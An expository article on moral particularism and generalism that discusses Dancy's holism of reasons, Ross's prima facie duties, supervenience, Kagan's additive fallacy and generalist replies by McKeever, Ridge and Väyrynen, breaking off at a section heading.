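# Moral particularism and the demand that moral judgments be systematized

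## What particularists and generalists disagree about

Moral particularism is a family of views that deny moral principles any fundamental role in what makes acts right or wrong, or in how people judge them. Moral generalism, the family of views that give principles such a role, includes most of the famous theories of ethics. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, for example, both thought that morality has a basic principle, though they disagreed about what it is.

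A dinner guest thinks of a funny remark. If the company is glum and would welcome a joke, its being funny is a reason to make it. If the joke is about the stammer of someone at the table, its being funny is a reason not to make it, because the others will laugh at him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) has a version of this example, and includes a setting where the humour is no reason either way. Generalists expect that some rule fixes which way the humour counts in each setting, even if nobody has stated it yet. Particularists think that there need not be such a rule, and that a perceptive guest can get the answer right without one.

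### Reasons, verdicts and moral facts

In this debate, a reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, and its valence is the direction in which it counts. Other reasons may outweigh it. For example, if a remark would hurt someone, that is a reason against making it, even when the person's need to hear it outweighs the hurt. The overall verdict is the judgment, based on all the reasons, that the act is right or wrong.

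Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. So for a realist, a judge of moral cases can be more or less accurate. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the moral facts, and it depends on the mix of cases, since a judge who goes wrong only in unusual cases will do well on a list of ordinary ones.

Particularists and generalists disagree about the structure of morality more than about its content or foundations, as Väyrynen points out in *Moral Particularism* (2011). Moral realism does not settle their dispute. Generalists include Mill and G. E. Moore, who took moral principles to capture moral facts, and R. M. Hare, who took them to express general prescriptions. John McDowell and David McNaughton are both realists and particularists, and McNaughton argued that his realism supports particularism.

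### Kinds of principle

Particularists can accept rules of thumb, and they can accept "murder is wrong" if "murder" simply means wrongful killing. They oppose genuine principles, which on Väyrynen's account must cover cases that have not happened and explain why acts are right or wrong. If "it is wrong to harm others" only summarized past harms, it would give no reason to think the next one would be wrong.

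Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, distinguishes absolute from contributory principles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. An absolute principle against breaking promises makes every breach wrong, while a contributory one counts every breach against an act but allows other features to make the act right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which usually calls contributory principles "pro tanto", gives the example of a lie that saves a life. The lie is wrong under an absolute principle against lying, but under a pro tanto principle it makes the act worse and the rescue may outweigh that.

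Dancy thinks that a morality made up of several absolute principles cannot allow for real conflict between reasons. Suppose that all acts of type A are wrong and all acts of type B are right. A single act of both types would refute one principle or the other. Classical utilitarianism, with its single principle, avoids this problem, but Dancy rejects it because he thinks more than one kind of thing matters morally. Contributory principles do allow for conflict, but they do not settle it, because each covers only one feature and the judge must still weigh the features against each other.

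A second distinction is between standards, which are principles that explain why acts are right or wrong, and guides, which are principles that people use in deciding what to do. The Stanford entry on the two camps illustrates this with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in but is useless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is decent advice but explains little. Utilitarians have mostly treated the principle of utility as a standard and left daily decisions to common-sense maxims. Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative, the demand to act only on maxims that one can will as universal law, to be both.

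Even a principle that guides well takes judgment to apply. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asks whether a jeep on a war memorial counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from the park. Generalists readily admit such puzzles. In a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004) with the same title, Chappell (2005) complains that particularists too often accuse their opponents of thinking that moral decisions are mechanical, which no serious generalist thinks.

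### Three demands that go by the name of consistency

Critics often accuse particularists of giving up on consistency, and with it on rational moral thought. These critics conflate three demands, which may be called non-contradiction, like treatment and systematization.

Non-contradiction requires that a person's moral judgments can all be true together. For example, no one may hold that a remark at dinner was wrong and also that the same remark, on the same occasion, was not wrong. Dancy accepts this requirement, but he argues that consistency demands nothing more of our beliefs about other things, and that critics who want more in ethics assume what they need to prove.

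Like treatment is the demand to judge two cases alike unless they differ in a relevant fact. It rests on supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act matched this one in the sum, the method, the client's trust, what the manager did with the money and everything that followed, it would have to be wrong too. Hare gave the idea a logical form, which he called universalizability. On his view, people contradict themselves if they judge two situations differently while admitting that the situations have the same universal descriptive properties. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) treats this as a thesis about the logic of moral judgments, from which nothing substantially moral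 follows. It rules out certain pairs of verdicts, but no single verdict on its own.

Particularists accept like treatment too. Dancy writes that all parties agree that there must be some relevant difference between two cases that one judges differently, and the two dinners plainly differ. The two sides disagree about whether it is enough that a difference exists, even if the judge has no idea what it is, or whether she must be able to suggest one, or even state it as a principle that covers all similar cases. Dancy says a generalist may insist on the principle, while a particularist would ask at most for a reason. He also rejects the stronger demand to choose alike whenever circumstances are merely similar. That seems right, since two similar cases may still differ in the one fact that matters.

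Particularists and generalists mostly agree that the general truths that follow from supervenience are not moral principles, because they are full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. In its strong form, supervenience is the thesis that whatever has a moral property F also has some non-moral property G, perhaps a very long description, such that nothing could have G and lack F. It follows that any act that fits a complete description of a right act and its whole world is also right. But such a description, Väyrynen notes, will include facts like the act's having taken place east of Hollywood. A weaker form of the thesis covers only things within the same possible world. It allows rightness to go with happiness in one world and with Kant's imperative in another, so it is of little help to someone reasoning about hypothetical cases. Supervenience is a claim that moral and non-moral facts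 vary together, and it does not explain why they do.

Caj Strandberg argues in *Particularism and Supervenience* (2008) that particularists who accept one specific form of moral supervenience must also accept that there are true moral principles. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith also start from supervenience, but their argument needs a further premise about how people learn moral words. It therefore depends on whether judging new cases well requires a pattern in the moral facts.

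Particularists dispute the remaining demand, systematization, which is to bring one's verdicts under a small set of principles and revise any verdicts that do not fit. Suppose that the dinner guest approves of the joke for the glum company, condemns the joke about the stammer, and approves of a joke about a stammer at a party where the guest of honour stammers and has asked for such a joke. These verdicts do not contradict one another, and the cases differ in relevant ways. If she then adopts the principle that one should never joke about a person's disability, she must drop her verdict on the party or amend the principle. Dropping the verdict makes her judgments less accurate if it was true, and more accurate if it was a lapse of taste.

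For a moral realist, the demand for systematization differs from the demands to avoid contradiction and to treat like cases alike. If a set of verdicts is contradictory, at least one of them is wrong. Given supervenience, on which cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way, the same is true of verdicts that treat like cases differently. But verdicts that don't fit a small set of principles may all be true, unless the moral facts themselves are codifiable, meaning that a finite and manageable set of principles can state them.

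### How the dispute arose

Particularists often trace their view to Aristotle, who warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than the subject allows. He held that moral generalizations are true only for the most part and that judgment of particular cases depends on perception. Scholars debate whether this makes him a particularist. Generalism has no obvious founder, probably because Kant, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick defended it by arguing for specific principles.

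A. C. Ewing may have been the first particularist in the modern sense. On some readings of *The Morality of Punishment* (1929), he argued that only two principled conceptions of morality are plausible: consequentialism, on which the rightness of acts depends on their results, and deontology, on which some duties bind regardless of results. He found neither defensible and concluded that morality is not principled. This argument depends on there being no other plausible principled conception, and W. D. Ross proposed another the following year.

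Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, held that there are several basic duties: to keep faith, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to distribute happiness by merit, to do good, to improve oneself and not to injure others. He called these prima facie duties, by which he meant real features of an act, not mere appearances. Such a feature would make the act one's duty if no other morally significant feature were present. In current terms, Ross's principles are contributory. He thought they were as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, but that people come to see them only by reflecting on particular cases.

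Ross was far less confident about overall verdicts. He argued that no principle determines what we ought to do from the several prima facie duties, and that our judgment of what we ought to do is only probable opinion, like our judgment of a poem's overall beauty. He rejected the view that one should always produce the most good, using the example of a promise that would bring 1,000 units of good to one person if kept and 1,001 to someone else if broken, all else being equal. Ross did not think one must break the promise, though a much larger gain might justify doing so. He preferred a theory that fits such convictions to a simpler one that does not. He allowed that some convictions are mistaken, but he would reject one only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. A generalist about contributory principles can therefore resist the systematization of overall verdicts.

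Dancy argued most directly against Hare. He reads both Hare and Ross as atomists, who hold that a fact that is a reason in one case is the same reason wherever it occurs, though other philosophers have contested this reading of Hare. According to Chappell, Dancy credits Hare with inventing the word "particularism". Hare used it for the denial of universalizability, a position that today's particularists do not hold. In 1979, McDowell gave a positive account in which a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, without applying universal principles. Dancy and McNaughton developed particularism from the 1980s on. Dancy did so chiefly by arguing for the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or a reason for the opposite, in another.

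### How strong a claim particularists make

Particularists differ over how much they deny, and only some of their claims bear on the accuracy of moral judgments. The boldest claim is that there are no moral principles. If this means that every finite set of absolute principles fails in some possible case, then a judge who always follows such a set will go wrong in that case, though not necessarily often. If she relies instead on contributory principles, which identify reasons for or against an act without settling the verdict, she can wrongly count a fact as a reason and still reach the right verdict because weightier reasons support it.

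Sceptical particularists claim only that we don't have enough reason to believe in any moral principles. Their view gives someone making a moral judgment no reason to expect that principles will mislead her, but it removes one reason to revise a confident verdict to fit them.

Richard Holton has defended principled particularism, the view that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, a judge with a short list of principles will meet cases that the list does not cover, and she risks avoidable error if she forces them under it instead of leaving the list open.

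In his later work Dancy settled on a weaker thesis, that the possibility of moral thought and judgment does not depend on a suitable supply of principles. Chappell objects that, taken literally, this is obviously true, just as it is possible to type a novel with one's elbows. The interesting claim is that people can judge well without principles. Even that claim does not imply that a judge who uses principles will be less accurate, since Dancy's thesis allows that morality may happen to follow patterns that principles capture.

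The remaining claim is the practical one that we ought not to let principles guide us. McNaughton called them "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". Someone who believes that true moral standards exist can still accept this claim, for instance on the grounds that people who rely on principles stop looking for features their principles leave out. Of all the claims, this one bears most plainly on the accuracy of moral judgments, and it depends at least partly on how people judge when they have rules to follow.

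## Dancy's case: a fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another

Dancy's main argument for particularism starts outside ethics. He thinks that a fact can count for a belief in one situation and against it in another, and that the same is true of the facts people weigh in everyday decisions, so he sees no grounds for expecting moral reasons to be more regular.

### From belief to morality

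If something looks red to a man, he ordinarily has a reason to believe that it is red. But if he knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is blue. Dancy, who uses this example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, insists that its looking red is then no reason at all to believe that it is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. This matters because atomists, who can easily accept that one reason often outweighs another, cannot accept that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and no reason for it, or a reason against it, in another.

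Dancy finds the same variation in reasons for action. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it may be a reason to do it for people protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Selim Berker (2013), in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, collects more examples from Dancy's books. Having done something before can be a reason to do it again or to do something else. A metaphor that is telling in one context may be trite in another.

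The moral examples follow the same pattern. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks it is not a reason if the lender stole the book from a library. The pleasure an act would bring is normally a reason to do it, but when a boy squashes worms for fun, his pleasure counts against what he is doing. Berker notes, however, that a utilitarian who values only pleasure will say that the boy's pleasure still counts in favour of the act, and that people who think otherwise are judging the boy rather than the act.

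Since 2000, according to Berker, Dancy has relied less on lists of examples and more on a general argument. He argues that holism is true of reasons for belief, non-moral reasons for action and aesthetic reasons, so it must be true of moral reasons too. Dancy defends this inference by saying he finds it incredible that moral reasons should have a logic of their own. He adds that nobody has managed to say which reasons are the moral ones. If he is right about that, generalists have the awkward view that people must reason in one way about some considerations and in another way about the rest, without being able to say which are which.

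The argument creates a presumption in favour of holism about moral reasons, which critics have tried to weaken. Berker doubts that everyone accepts holism even about belief. Some philosophers would say that knowing about the drug gives the man a further reason, which outweighs how the thing looks. The drug example may also be untypical, since it is much harder to imagine how one's grounds for believing that one exists could count against believing it. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two leading generalists, reject the comparison between belief and morality because they hold that anything can be a reason to believe anything, whereas there are relatively few kinds of moral reason. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, still thinks that Dancy's comparison is a reasonable working hypothesis. That seems fair, but a working hypothesis only puts the burden of proof on generalists,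 who may be able to meet it in the case of particular moral reasons.

### One promise and the roles that facts can play

Holists need to explain how a fact can stop being a reason. Dancy answers that facts can matter to a case in several ways, only one of which is being a reason.

Suppose a woman promises to drive her neighbour to the hospital on Friday. Her promise is a reason to drive him. She also made the promise freely, and she is able to drive. Dancy would call these two facts enablers. Without them the promise would give her no reason to drive him, but they do not themselves count in favour of driving him. If the neighbour had threatened her to get the promise, the threats would be a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason.

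Other facts can make a reason stronger (intensifiers) or weaker (attenuators). If nobody else can take the neighbour to his appointment, the woman's promise counts for more. If the appointment is routine and he could easily move it, her promise counts for less. In Dancy's own examples, someone is in trouble and needs help. A bystander's reason to help her is stronger if nobody else is around, and weaker if the trouble is all her own fault.

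In *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, Mark Vorobej (2012) goes through Dancy's treatment of a promise line by line. Someone has promised to do something, did not promise under duress, is able to do it and has no greater reason not to, and therefore ought to do it. Dancy counts the lack of a greater reason as an enabler, but it enables the conclusion that the person ought to keep the promise, whereas the lack of duress enables the promise to be a reason at all. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her neighbour somewhere on Friday, but that day she comes across an injured child who needs the car more urgently. She ought to take the child, but her promise still counts, and she owes the neighbour at least a phone call. If he had threatened her into promising, she would owe him nothing.

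The phone call helps show which kind of case one is in. Väyrynen points out that a reason still counts when stronger reasons outweigh it, and it may leave a duty to compensate someone or a ground for regret. A reason that a disabler has removed leaves no such duty or ground for regret.

Vorobej thinks that Dancy has more categories than he needs. On Vorobej's analysis, enablers, intensifiers and attenuators all change how much support a reason gives, except where they are reasons themselves. For instance, "she promised freely" might just be a fuller statement of the woman's reason. He offers this as a refinement of Dancy's view, and particularists could accept most of it. But they need some distinction between facts that are reasons and facts that affect whether other facts are reasons. Without it, a critic can say that no single reason has varied, because the woman has a reason when she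 promises freely that she would have lacked if she had promised under threat.

### Why Dancy keeps the conditions out of the reason

Many generalists say the woman's reason was that she had freely promised to do something permissible that she was able to do, not simply that she had promised. This more specific fact may well count in favour of keeping the promise in every case where it holds.

In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), by Garrett Cullity and Richard Holton, Cullity sets out three arguments for including the conditions under which a fact counts as a reason in the reason itself. The first is that a fact can be a reason for an act only if it guarantees that there is a reason. The fact that an act would be enjoyable doesn't guarantee this, because sadistic enjoyment gives nobody a reason. The full reason must therefore be at least that one would enjoy the act non-sadistically,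 even though this would be an odd reason to give for going to the pub. The second argument, from Joseph Raz, is that a reason just is what counts in an act's favour, so anything relevant to evaluating the act should be part of the reasons for or against it. The third, from Roger Crisp, is that the names of virtues and vices pick out the real reasons. Lying is not always dishonest, and when it is wrong, the ultimate reason is its dishonesty.

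Dancy objects that enlarging the reason in this way has no obvious stopping point. One adds that the promise was freely made, then that the act is not immoral, then something else. His deeper objection is that even a complete list would not itself be the reason. The list would guarantee that it contains a reason, but the absence of threats would still not count in favour of driving to the hospital.

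Dancy illustrated the point with a murder inquiry in an interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM Magazine*. Investigators find the gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think him guilty. The gun does not look planted. That is no further evidence against the butler, but if the gun did look planted, its being in his cupboard would be a reason to think him innocent. Dancy applies this to principles. If someone refutes "all F acts are wrong" by finding an F act that is also G and is not wrong, the usual response is to replace the principle with "all acts that are F and not G are wrong". Dancy replies that an act's not being G may do nothing to make it wrong, and may only allow its being F to make it wrong. This is a good objection to treating the new principle as a statement of what makes acts wrong, but it does not show that the principle has exceptions.

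Berker thinks the worry about stopping points is weaker than it looks, since it is hard to think of more than three or four enablers for any of Dancy's examples. He also notes that Dancy's opponents can deny that Dancy separated the reason from the enabler correctly, without having to claim that the two add up to a bigger reason.

Cullity rejects all three arguments for the longer reasons. He starts from the idea that a reason must be able to motivate a rational person who is aware of it. This requirement seems to favour shorter reasons, because people who go to the pub for enjoyment are rarely moved by the thought that their enjoyment is not sadistic. McKeever and Ridge's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another difficulty, raised by Anthony Price. If every reason is a large bundle of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful whether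 people act for reasons at all.

Väyrynen doubts that examples can settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the reason is in each example. The disagreement may also have little effect on verdicts since, as Cullity observes, both sides can agree about when a person has a reason. A judge who calls freedom from duress an enabler and a judge who calls it part of the reason can give the same verdict on every promise. A judge who remembers only that promises count, and forgets the conditions, becomes less accurate.

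### Dancy's objections to Ross

Dancy has some sympathy with Ross, who accepted that many things matter morally and that they can conflict. But Dancy denies that each always matters in the same way.

Dancy begins with counterexamples. Suppose a man promises on Monday not to keep his next three promises, and on Tuesday promises to lend a friend his ladder. Dancy suggests that having promised may then be no reason to lend the ladder, or even a reason not to. Ross can easily reply that the man has made two conflicting promises, and that each still counts in favour of keeping it. A promise made under threat is a better counterexample, because no second promise competes with it. Dancy also thinks that with a little ingenuity one can find a case in which the truth of a statement is a reason not to make it. Suppose a violent man asks where his wife is hiding. A false answer would not endanger her,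 so the truth of the right answer counts against giving it.

A follower of Ross can answer some counterexamples by distinguishing basic duties from derived ones. In Dancy's illustration, the fact that his son Hugh expects to see him in London is sometimes a reason to go and sometimes not. The follower of Ross will say that when it is a reason, it depends on a basic duty that never varies, such as the duty to keep one's promises. In Crisp's version of this idea, the virtues are constant, so an act's being generous, honest or just always counts in its favour. Dancy replies that it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that this is no reason to wipe it. This example is much less clear than the one about the drug, because one could also say that the torturer's comfort counts for a little and his victims count for vastly more.

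Dancy asks why a fact that counts for an act in one case must count for it in every case. Generalists tend to answer that, if it does not, something must explain the difference. Dancy agrees, and says other differences between the cases will explain it. Perhaps the second case lacks something the fact needed in order to count for the act. The need for an explanation therefore gives generalists no advantage.

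Dancy's last objection concerns how anyone could know that a reason is constant. Ross held that people first see in a particular case that a promise counts, and then grasp, by what he called intuitive induction, that promises always count. Dancy asks what a person could see in one case that would show how a feature works in all the others. The only answer he can find is to define mattering much as Ross defined a prima facie duty. On this definition, a feature matters in a case if it would decide what to do whenever it was the only feature that mattered. If this definition is right, the general claim follows from the single case, because what is true of the feature in one case is true of it in all.

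Dancy argues that this test does not work. Any feature, even the colour of someone's shoelaces, would pass, because it would decide the issue if it were the only one that mattered. One could instead try to imagine a case in which the feature is the only one present, but there is no such case, because no act could be kind, for example, and have no other features.

The test would also miss features that matter only when other features do. Dancy's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. He thinks one prisoner has reasons only if the other does too. He compares the test to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

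These objections block Ross's inference from one case to all cases. His principles could still be true, and a generalist might accept them because they fit a wide range of convictions about cases.

### Kagan on pairs of cases

Shelly Kagan criticized a similar inference from one pair of cases to all others. Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in a single factor. If one case seems no worse than the other, they conclude that the factor never matters in itself. James Rachels, for example, imagined two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith does so, while Jones finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

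Kagan attacked this inference in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that Rachels assumed that if a factor matters at all, it will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This in turn assumes that an act's moral status is a sum, to which each factor adds a separate amount. Weight is additive in this way. Christoph Fehige's *In the balance* (2005) gives the example of a lump of butter, which adds the same weight to any pile.

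Kagan asked why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way. Suppose that an act's badness were the product of two factors, x and y. Raising x from 1 to 2 would make no difference when y is 0, but would add 5 when y is 5. Someone who tested x only where y is 0 would wrongly conclude that x never matters. Kagan also observed that another pair of cases, as well matched as Rachels's, might make killing seem far worse than letting die. If it were valid to generalize from each pair, killing would be both worse and no worse than letting die.

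Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant on which a factor changes direction. It is better that a virtuous person is happy than unhappy, but better that a vicious person is unhappy than happy. On a simple additive rule, the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

Under this rule, happiness would have to make the same difference to the virtuous and the vicious. But Brown shows that the rule is absurd. Since "X and X" is just X, it implies that v(X) = 2v(X), so that everything has a value of zero. The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. Brown's corrected rule is:

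v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

This rule is compatible with the Kantian view. Brown concludes that if propositions are what have value, additivity hardly constrains how good or bad whole situations are. A philosopher can therefore still treat value as a sum, but she cannot use the sum to argue that because happiness improves the lives of the virtuous, it also improves the lives of the vicious.

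Kagan's point only partly supports Dancy. Multiplying a factor by a positive number changes how much it counts but not its direction, so a philosopher can reject addition and still think that every reason always counts in the same direction. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992), Kagan calls an act's status a function of its factors. If the only way to save a drowning person is to steal a boat, both the rescue and the theft are inputs to the function. Such a function may still be a rule, even if it is more complicated than a sum.

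### What other cases can teach

Dancy still thinks people can learn from other cases. He denies that a feature must matter in the present case because it mattered in an earlier one, but he accepts that it may well matter and that one should check whether it does. He even allows that some cases are so hard that nobody could see the right answer without first thinking about others. When two people disagree, one of them can also describe a simpler case, where the feature's effect is clear, and suggest that it has the same effect in the harder one.

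Critics reply that moral thought becomes irrational if reasons need not stay the same from case to case. Dancy sees no inconsistency in this, since he takes consistency to require only non-contradiction. Critics also argue that, without a requirement to choose alike in similar circumstances, moral choice would be no different from choosing between rum truffles and peppermint creams. Dancy answers that it is enough of a difference that people have weighty reasons when they face moral choices and normally have nothing like them when they pick chocolates.

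Dancy finds it harder to explain how people learn from moral experience. His example is an adolescent who has never accepted that tact is a virtue, but comes to see its importance in one situation and can then apply the lesson elsewhere. A generalist will say that the adolescent has learned a principle. Dancy says the adolescent has learned what sort of difference tact can make, and therefore what to look out for.

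Dancy compares this kind of knowledge to knowing the meaning of "and". Competent speakers understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although "and" does not simply join two statements in any of them. They know a range of contributions the word can make, which share no common core. Likewise, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that an act's cruelty can make, and can recognize new ones.

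This account plausibly explains how people learn from experience where to look, but it explains less about how they then reach a correct verdict. Väyrynen suspects that this step would be quite complicated if particularism were true, and worries about people who are still trying to improve their judgment. Knowing that tact can help, hurt or make no difference is of limited use to an adolescent who cannot yet tell which it will do in a given case.

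### When similar cases get different verdicts

Suppose the woman in the earlier example thinks she must keep her promise to the neighbour but need not keep a very similar promise to his brother. A moral realist has reason to care how much of the difference she must be able to explain, because this affects how accurate her moral judgments are.

If she need not say anything, she can dislike the brother and attribute her verdict to a difference she cannot name. If she must offer a principle, she might have to say that promises made under pestering bind less, and apply this to promises other people have made to her. This requirement would also make her give up a true verdict whenever she saw the difference but could not work out how far it extended.

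The middle option on Dancy's list fits holism best. It requires her only to suggest what the difference might be. She might say that the brother pestered her until she gave in, without claiming that pestering weakens every promise. Other people can then check whether he did and argue about whether it matters, even if no one yet knows how pestering affects promises in general.

### What holism leaves open

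Holism is a claim about what is possible. McKeever and Ridge explain it as the view that any fact that is a reason could count differently in another case, and they note that some facts may still count the same way in every actual case. Dancy later even allows that there may be reasons that could not vary at all, but he thinks they would be constant because of their particular content, not because they are reasons. Berker points out that this is weaker than saying that every reason varies in some possible case.

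Crisp calls holism weak if it allows for constant reasons and strong if it rules them out. In *Ethics without reasons?*, he argues against the strong version, partly because the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being seems always to count against the act. This example is powerful, but it does not count against the weak version. Cullity defends a mixed view of this kind, on which some descriptive facts change their valence and others never do.

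A judge's accuracy therefore depends on whether a fact counts the same way across the cases she actually meets. If animal suffering counts against an act in all of them, she loses no accuracy by assuming that it always does. If one promise in twenty gives no reason to keep it, and she assumes that every promise does, she will weigh the reasons wrongly in that case, though she may still reach the right verdict.

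Schroeder suggests that Dancy's real target is the idea that there can be reasons only if something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. On that reading, Dancy can accept a few constant reasons, as long as the others do not all derive from them. But Dancy had once hoped to show more, and at times he claimed, rashly by his own account, that holism makes moral principles impossible. He told Marshall that McKeever and Ridge had persuaded him that holism does not even entail particularism, since reasons may vary according to a rule, and that he had to find another argument for his conclusion.

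## The generalist reply: reasons that vary can still follow rules

McKeever and Ridge changed Dancy's mind by pointing out that a fact can count differently in different cases and still follow a rule. One such rule might be that a promise counts in favour of keeping it unless the promiser acted under duress or promised to do something wrong. The table applies this rule to four versions of the woman's promise to drive her neighbour to the hospital.

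| What she promises | Does she act under duress? | Would it be wrong to do? | Does the promise count in favour of doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drive her neighbour to the hospital | No | No | Yes |
| To drive him to the hospital, after he threatens her | Yes | No | No |
| To drive him to a burglary | No | Yes | No |
| To drive him to a burglary, after he threatens her | Yes | Yes | No |

Her promise is a reason in the first row but not in the other three. It varies just as holists say reasons can, yet one sentence covers every row. A rule can also let the same feature count for an act in some cases and against it in others. Someone might hold, for example, that the pleasure an act would bring counts in its favour unless the pleasure is sadistic, in which case it counts against the act. As Schroeder observes, such a rule only has to sort the possible cases by whether a feature is a reason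 for an act, a reason against it, or neither.

Both sides had tended to overlook that reasons can vary and still follow rules. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, notes that particularists worked on showing that reasons vary and assumed that generalism would then be false. Many generalists agreed that a principle must name a feature that always counts the same way, so they thought they had to refute holism. Some of them relied on holism without noticing. Brad Hooker's principle about lying, for example, makes an exception for people who have agreed to try to deceive one another, as in games of bluff, so whether a lie counts against an act depends on the context.

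McKeever and Ridge suggest in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Kant's view of happiness has the same structure. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in favour of it when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise does not count at all. This would make Kant, a prominent generalist, a holist about happiness.

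Schroeder's example of a divine command theory goes further. On this theory, every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. Its defenders cannot add that disobeying God is wrong in its own right, because God's commands would not explain that wrong. So no kind of act is wrong in itself, and what is wrong depends on what God has commanded, but a single rule without exceptions covers every case.

For a moral realist, the table shows that a judge who works by rules can be accurate even if holism is true, as long as her rule includes the conditions that make the reasons vary. If she has learned from ordinary cases that promises always count, she will weigh the reasons wrongly in three of the four rows, but if she has learned the whole rule, she will get every row right. The rule in the table makes no exception for fraud, however, so she would have to add one to handle a case where the neighbour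 got his promise by pretending to be ill. Väyrynen's version of the case, which he adapts from Dancy, requires that there was no fraud or manipulation and that the promiser was not literally insane.

Holism leaves open whether such additions ever end. *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), also by McKeever and Ridge, connects this to how many kinds of reason there are. Particularists tend to let almost anything be a reason in the right setting, even the colour of someone's shoelaces. If there were only a manageable number of possible reasons, principles could much more plausibly capture them. So particularists need to claim that there are unmanageably many possible reasons, as well as that reasons vary with context.

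According to the review of *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McKeever and Ridge think that particularism plausibly entails holism, but that holism does not entail particularism. If they are right, a good argument for atomism would refute particularism, whereas generalism is compatible with either view of reasons.

### Cosmic accidents

Dancy replied that it is not enough for principles to be consistent with holism. Given holism, he wrote, it would be "a sort of cosmic accident" if a set of contributory principles captured a whole workable morality, because nothing about reasons requires them to fall into such a pattern. Margaret Little, another particularist, says that any principles we came across would be "serendipitous". Chappell takes the point to be that generalists who accept holism bear the burden of argument and need some reason to think that principles cover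 enough cases to form the core of morality.

McKeever and Ridge answer that whether principles would be accidents depends on what moral properties are, which holism does not settle. Suppose that being good just is being a pleasure without malice, as heat is molecular kinetic energy. Pleasure would then be good in some cases and not in others, and the principle specifying when it is good would not be an accident. This answer works only for people who accept such an identity. Moore, for example, was a generalist who denied that goodness is identical with any natural property.

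Without relying on such an identity, Väyrynen argues that whenever a fact is a moral reason, something explains why it is one. He calls this the basis of the reason. Holism makes the need for a basis more pressing, because if a fact counts in one case but not in another, both need explaining. His main example comes from luck egalitarians, who think we have reason to favour people who are worse off than others when distributing benefits, but only if they are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Luck egalitarians object to inequality because it is unfair, and they do not think it unfair when people end up worse off by choice. Unfairness therefore explains both why inequality counts when it does and why it sometimes does not. One might similarly suggest that promises bind because they let people take on obligations by choice, which would explain why promises made under threat do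 not bind.

Dancy accepts that every particular moral truth has an explanation, but he thinks these explanations are "stubbornly particular" and need not generalize. This is hard to believe of the luck egalitarian's explanation, because if unfairness makes one inequality matter, one would expect it to make others matter too. Dancy could say that some further condition might stop unfairness from counting elsewhere, but that condition would also need explaining. Väyrynen's argument is strongest where people can say why a fact counts, and it gives them little reason to expect a manageable rule where they cannot. McKeever and Ridge's further argument, from the ability of wise people to judge new cases, does not depend on finding the basis of each reason.

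The charge of accident also matters less to someone who has found true principles than to someone deciding whether to trust a proposed set. If a judge's principles are true and cover all her cases, they will lead her to accurate verdicts even if such principles exist only by a fluke. But if she thinks only a fluke could make a set of principles complete, she has less reason to give up a confident verdict when it does not fit her principles.

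### Whether principles explain anything

Generalists have recently disagreed about what principles contribute to moral explanations. Suppose that the woman promised freely, stayed at home on Friday for no good reason, and so acted wrongly. Gideon Rosen and David Enoch hold that part of what makes her act wrong is a moral principle connecting breaking promises with wrongness, which Rosen calls a bridge law. Without that principle, they think, breaking the promise would not be enough to make her act wrong. Similarly, what a driver did with his car makes his parking illegal only together with a law about parking.

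Berker disagrees. He argued in 2019, as McKeever and Ridge summarize in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that her breaking the promise fully explains why the act is wrong. The principle is "explanation-serving" because it identifies the kind of fact that makes such acts wrong, but it is not part of what makes this act wrong.

The disagreement affects what else a generalist must believe. If bridge laws do not rest on any non-moral facts, then Rosen and Enoch are committed to non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are not natural facts. Berker's account lets generalists avoid that commitment. It also gives principles a smaller role, which particularists may find easier to accept, since Dancy later objected to the idea that reasons depend on principles. A principle can be true on both accounts and will fit the same cases on either, so the disagreement does not affect the accuracy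 of verdicts.

### Whole reasons

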